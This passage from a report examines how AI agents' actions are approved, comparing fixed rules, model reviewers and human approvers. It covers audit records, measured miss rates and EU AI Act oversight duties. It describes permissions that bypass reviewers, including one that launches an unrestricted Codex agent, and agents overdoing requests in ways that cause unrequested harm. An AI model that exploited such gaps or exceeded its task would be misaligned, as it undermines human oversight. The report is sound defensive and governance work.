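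An auditor can recompute every decision made in the first two steps and concentrate her sampling on the third. She should look especially closely at the rules that let actions run without review. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had granted the broad "python" permission that the company warns against. One configuration always allowed a command that starts another Codex agent with its restrictions off. Users are less likely to notice an overly broad permission than an overly broad prohibition, because only the prohibition stops their work.

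### Which policies suit which method

A policy suits a fixed rule if code can check compliance before the action runs, using data that the acting agent cannot alter. Hong and colleagues examined whether code could enforce the policies in three benchmarks, covering customer service, an in-car assistant and medical records. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%), and 88 of those 93 needed only simple checks, such as whether a ticket belongs to the customer. The other requirements concerned tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense.

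This seems to conflict with Kang and colleagues' finding that 29 of 43 airline requirements depended on the conversation or earlier tool results. But Hong and colleagues allowed for changes to the system around the agent. With a confirmation button, for example, code can reliably record a click instead of having to interpret a "yes" in a chat, which it may misread.

An organisation can also reword a policy so that code can enforce it. One benchmark's policy forbids offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and deciding whether a customer has asked requires judgment. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Code can check this, but a customer who asks for "something for my trouble" would get nothing.

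| Policy | What decides it | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Do not cancel a trip after any part has been flown | Flight dates in the database | Fixed rule |
| Obtain the customer's agreement before a change | A click, or a message in the chat | Fixed rule for a click; for a message, a model's label that a rule then checks |
| Pay only people the user has named or paid before | The user's messages and payment history | Fixed rule |
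| Share only links that serve the user's request | What the user meant | Reviewer |
| Offer compensation only if the customer asks | What counts as asking | Reviewer, or a stricter fixed rule |

A rule can reasonably refuse more legitimate work when one wrong approval could do more harm. A rule that refuses one legitimate payment in ten may be worth having if a bad payment cannot be recovered, but the same refusal rate would be hard to justify for internal messages.

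The evidence for fixed rules comes largely from agents with narrow jobs. Of the 80 safety benchmarks Hong and colleagues reviewed, only five included checkable rules for an agent's behaviour across all its tasks, and all five concerned agents with a fixed range of tasks and tools. Nobody can list in advance everything a general coding agent might properly do. Fixed rules can still protect particular things, such as a production database, but most decisions about unfamiliar commands will need a model reviewer or a person.

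## Model reviewers compared with human approvers, and who answers for the verdict

Companies have long relied on people for decisions that no rule covers, yet nobody can rerun a person's approval either. A manager who approves an email on Monday might refuse the same email on Friday because she is tired or has just heard about an incident. Auditors still accept her approval. If an approval counted as evidence only when a second attempt was certain to give the same result, companies would have to give up human sign-off as well as model reviewers.

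Kaptein and colleagues require only policies to be deterministic, and treat both human approvals and model verdicts as steps in the path. Repeatability therefore can't be the reason to trust a person's approval more than a model's. If anything, it is a reason to trust the model's more, because an auditor can send the model the stored input 20 times, while a person asked 20 times remembers her earlier answers.

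### What a named approver provides

An approval is useful to an auditor largely because of the evidence that supports it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, writes that "an organizational chart is not an oversight control". The evidence IAPP looks for is a named reviewer, her authority to decide, the event that triggers her intervention, the escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. A model reviewer can supply some of this evidence.

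| | Human approver | Model reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A named employee | A model name and version, which may not identify the exact system |
| Authority | The organisation assigns it to her | Someone configured its power to release actions |
| Duties | She can face consequences for neglecting them | None; the organisation can only reconfigure or replace it |
| Questioning | She can describe what she knew, including facts outside the record | A new call produces a new answer from the stored text |
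| Known error rate | Organisations seldom measure it | The organisation can test it on thousands of cases |

A human approver's duties and ability to answer questions are the hardest things to replace with a model reviewer. Suppose an approver let an agent delete a database because a colleague had phoned to say it was obsolete. The log doesn't contain the call, but the auditor can ask the approver about it and then ask the colleague. A model reviewer would have had only its input, so the auditor would have nothing further to ask about. If the auditor asks the model why it allowed the deletion, it will generate an explanation, but it has no memory of the earlier review.

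A person's account of why she approved an action may also be mistaken or self-serving. But she knows in advance that someone may ask her for it, which gives her a reason to examine the action before she approves it. Researchers can measure whether people do this.

### How often people stop a dangerous command

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, compared with 93% in its March post, and suggested that many approve by reflex. The approval rate is weak evidence of this, because most prompts concern harmless commands. Codex's reviewer, a model that doesn't get tired, approved 99% of the requests it received. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which is stronger evidence, though a user may reject a plan because she prefers another design.

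Anthropic also tested attention directly. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of the text of one genuine permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the reviewer. The full breakdown follows from the counts it published:

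| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the reviewer stopped 89%. Together they would have stopped 89.6%, so adding a routine approval prompt to the reviewer would have made almost no difference. The testers stopped about 15% of the dangerous commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so people and the reviewer tended to miss the same commands, as two models often do.

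Testers also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline may reflect fatigue, but testers who approve quickly may also get through more prompts and so make up more of the late-session results. The post does not report whether Anthropic chose the position of the planted command at random, which would help separate the two explanations.

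The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a mistake. A developer whose own data was at risk might read more carefully. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study can't show whether people become more careful after a mistake. The set-up may also have made the reviewer's task easier, since a command swapped in from outside is unlikely to match anything the user asked for. In Anthropic's March test on real cases, where the agent was overdoing a genuine request, the reviewer caught 83%.

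More fundamentally, Anthropic gives no false positive rates for the study, even though a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it reported the results in an announcement that made the product the default. Even so, these limits are unlikely to reverse the result for routine prompts, because the reviewer alone stopped 800 commands and the testers alone stopped 6.

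Anthropic's other comparison uses real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and may have chosen differently for risky work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't give the risk of an ordinary session in either mode.

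Neither comparison measured how well an expert does when carefully reviewing one important change. Anthropic wrote in March that the reviewer is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. In its August announcement, it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### Approvals given in advance

Often a person approves a whole class of commands before the agent has proposed any of them. Trębacz and colleagues describe how frequent approval prompts lead to this. Some users switch to full access, which removes the sandbox's restrictions, and others write overly broad permission rules. Those who keep the prompts may approve commands they don't understand because they are tired or lack expertise.

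Such standing approvals appear to be common, according to Anthropic's figures. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of its command-line tool had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

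An organisation's written policy may require a developer to approve every command, while its developers' settings approve most of them automatically. An auditor comparing human approval with a model reviewer should look at those settings first. A setting that approves commands automatically is a human decision, but the person who chose it did so without seeing the commands that later ran.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

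The European Union's AI Act is the main law that sets specific logging and oversight duties for AI systems, though most of these duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a public benefit. A general coding assistant usually isn't high-risk, but an agent that processes applications for public aid could be. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it.

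Kaptein and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the high-risk duties would take effect that August. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, has postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

- Systems in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and public benefits, must comply from 2 December 2027.
- Systems that are part of products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I must comply from 2 August 2028.

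A system put on the market before the new requirements apply to it generally does not have to meet them until its design changes significantly. Vendors have replaced the models in their reviewers within months, and it is an open question whether this counts as a significant change.

Article 12 of the Act, in the European Commission's online edition, requires that high-risk systems can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and to monitor the system in use. Article 12 prescribes particular fields only for certain biometric identification systems, whose logs must identify the people who verified each result. A provider could therefore satisfy the wording of Article 12 with a log that omits the exact input a reviewer received, which is what an auditor needs most.

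Providers must keep these logs for at least six months, to the extent that they control them, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Deployers must keep the logs under their control for the same minimum period, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period.

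When a reviewer runs on a vendor's servers, its records may not be under the organisation's control. Article 19 does not oblige the vendor to keep them if it supplies only the reviewer and is not the provider of the high-risk system. The organisation should therefore obtain the records itself or secure access to them by contract. Six months may be too short to keep records of a disputed decision, so the organisation should set its own retention period according to how long people have to challenge the outcome.

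Human oversight has more detailed requirements. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text, under which providers must design high-risk systems so that "natural persons", meaning human beings, can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
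- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 also requires deployers to give this task to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These are close to the qualities that make a human approval acceptable in an audit.

### Whether a model reviewer counts as human oversight

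A model reviewer cannot be the overseer under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, because it is not a natural person. The clearest case is remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, so one person and one model would not be enough. The Act allows exceptions to this two-person requirement in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

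But Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, and a provider can build oversight measures into the system. A model reviewer could reasonably serve as one of those measures if it helps people notice problems and intervene. For example, it might check every step of an agent that handles aid applications and send doubtful ones to a caseworker, who can reverse the agent's decisions and stop the agent. If the caseworker never looks at the cases or cannot change the result, the reviewer does not meet the oversight requirement, however accurate it is.

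Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), says in a non-binding guide that a human must be present at some point in the process and that people cannot hand over control completely. It also accepts that human intervention in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable. The less oversight a person can exercise, the more checking and governance the agency expects. A model reviewer could provide some of that checking.

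The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is classed as high-risk, because it does not change what the system is for. By the same reasoning, adding a model reviewer probably won't take a system out of the high-risk class either.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) looked to forthcoming standards to guide such tests, and the European ones are still drafts. The first part of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) covers logging and went out for comment in May. A further part, on human oversight, was open for comment until 7 October, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, the German standards body. DIN says this part is mainly for organisations that supply AI systems or put them into service. DIN's *Information technology*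 (2025) lists a separate international draft with guidance on human oversight, whose comment period ended in February 2026.

Until the standards are final, an organisation has to justify its own arrangement. Kaptein and colleagues argue that sending every action to a person would satisfy the letter of Article 14 while defeating its purpose, and the testers' 13.6% supports their argument. That result does not show that a model can replace the person, and the Act requires someone who can understand the system, override it and stop it. An organisation can use the model reviewer to send fewer cases to a person, so that the person has time to consider each one.

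### Who answers for a wrong verdict

AESIA's guide places final responsibility for an AI system's actions on people at the provider and at the organisation using it. That rules out blaming the model, but several people may have contributed to one wrong verdict. In Claude Code, Anthropic writes the default rules, a customer's administrators can change them, and the user can authorise particular actions in messages. An auditor can often use the record to trace a bad action to one of these decisions.

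| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer misapplied a clear rule | The vendor, and whoever decided to rely on the reviewer for such actions | The stored input, and test results from before deployment |
| A custom exception allowed the action | Whoever wrote and approved the exception | The policy version and its change history |
| A standing permission bypassed the reviewer | The user or administrator who granted it | The settings in force at the time |
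| The user explicitly requested the action | The user, if she had the authority | Her message and her role |
| The engine ignored a denial | Whoever operates the engine | A replay of the log |

The vendor's share of responsibility is often the hardest to establish, because the customer cannot inspect the model. Vendors also warn customers about their products' limits. Trębacz and colleagues say Auto-review does not guarantee security, and Anthropic says auto mode does not eliminate risk. An organisation that let a reviewer approve production changes unattended, against the vendor's advice, would struggle to put all the blame on the vendor. Article 26 also requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the instructions for use, and to suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk of the kind the Act defines.

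For high-risk systems, the Act requires the provider to have a written agreement with any company whose model, tool or component it builds into the system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. For a model reviewer, this could reasonably include its error rates, notice of changes to its model or default rules, and access to review records.

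The requirement does not cover tools and components that a supplier makes public under an open-source licence, but the exemption excludes general-purpose AI models. OpenAI has published Auto-review's code as open source, so the exemption might cover that code, but not the OpenAI model that makes the judgments.

An organisation can also become a provider itself, for example by adapting a general agent to assess aid applications. The original provider must then supply documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. An organisation should therefore read the original provider's terms before starting such a project.

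These provisions allocate duties under the Act, but who pays compensation after a harmful action depends on contracts and liability law.

Within the organisation, one named person should approve each version of the reviewer's policy and the kinds of action it may decide. Her approval covers thousands of verdicts she will never read, so she needs to know how many errors to expect. If the reviewer judges 100,000 actions a year, of which 100 are dangerous, and misses 17% of the dangerous ones, she is accepting that it will let through about 17 dangerous actions a year. If that is too many, she can limit the reviewer to fewer kinds of action. An auditor can later ask her why she thought the number acceptable.

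### When a reviewer should pass a case to a person

Kaptein and colleagues regard deciding when to ask a person, and what to show them, as the main task in governing human approvals. Both coding products ask the user mainly after denials. In OpenAI's snapshot, this left the user with three questions instead of 720. At five minutes each, careful review would take 15 minutes instead of 60 hours.

This saves a great deal of time, but a person never sees an action that the reviewer wrongly allows. If the reviewer misses 17% of dangerous actions, asking a person about every denial leaves that figure unchanged. An organisation therefore needs triggers that do not depend on the verdict:

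- A fixed rule sends certain irreversible or costly actions to a person, such as deleting a production database, whatever the reviewer concludes.
- The engine asks a person when two calls to the reviewer disagree, or when the recorded probability of "allow" is close to one half.
- A missing verdict pauses the action until a person decides.
- A person examines a random sample of allowed actions. If she does so afterwards, this can't prevent harm, but it helps to estimate how much the reviewer misses.

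If a fixed rule sent a person 20 production changes on top of the three questions in the snapshot, she would need just under two hours for all 23. The reviewer should also ask a person when it recognises a danger but cannot tell whether the user consented. This trigger is less dependable than a fixed rule because a reviewer can mistake weak evidence for consent, as Claude Code's reviewer did.

Claude Code's auto mode has a hard block on sending code or secrets outside the organisation. A user who wants to do so must leave auto mode or run the command herself, and she is then personally responsible for it. The organisation's logs should still record what she did, because the action no longer passes through the reviewer.

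An approval request should sometimes go to someone other than the user who gave the agent its task. If an agent proposes to cancel another team's job, the user may want it cancelled but lack the authority to decide, so the request should go to someone on the team that owns the job. The approver needs to see the exact action, the facts that make it risky and the user's original request. Approvers would be less likely to simply agree with the reviewer's verdict if they saw it only after forming their own view, but they would take longer to decide.

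The approver's decision goes into the path with her name, the time and the material on her screen. How long she took is also useful, because an approval given two seconds after a 200-line script appeared is poor evidence that anyone read it. An organisation can also use Anthropic's method and occasionally show its approvers a harmless imitation of a dangerous request. If they stop 40 out of 50, the true rate at which they stop such requests is probably between 67% and 89%. The organisation can then compare its human approvers' measured error rate with the model reviewer's.
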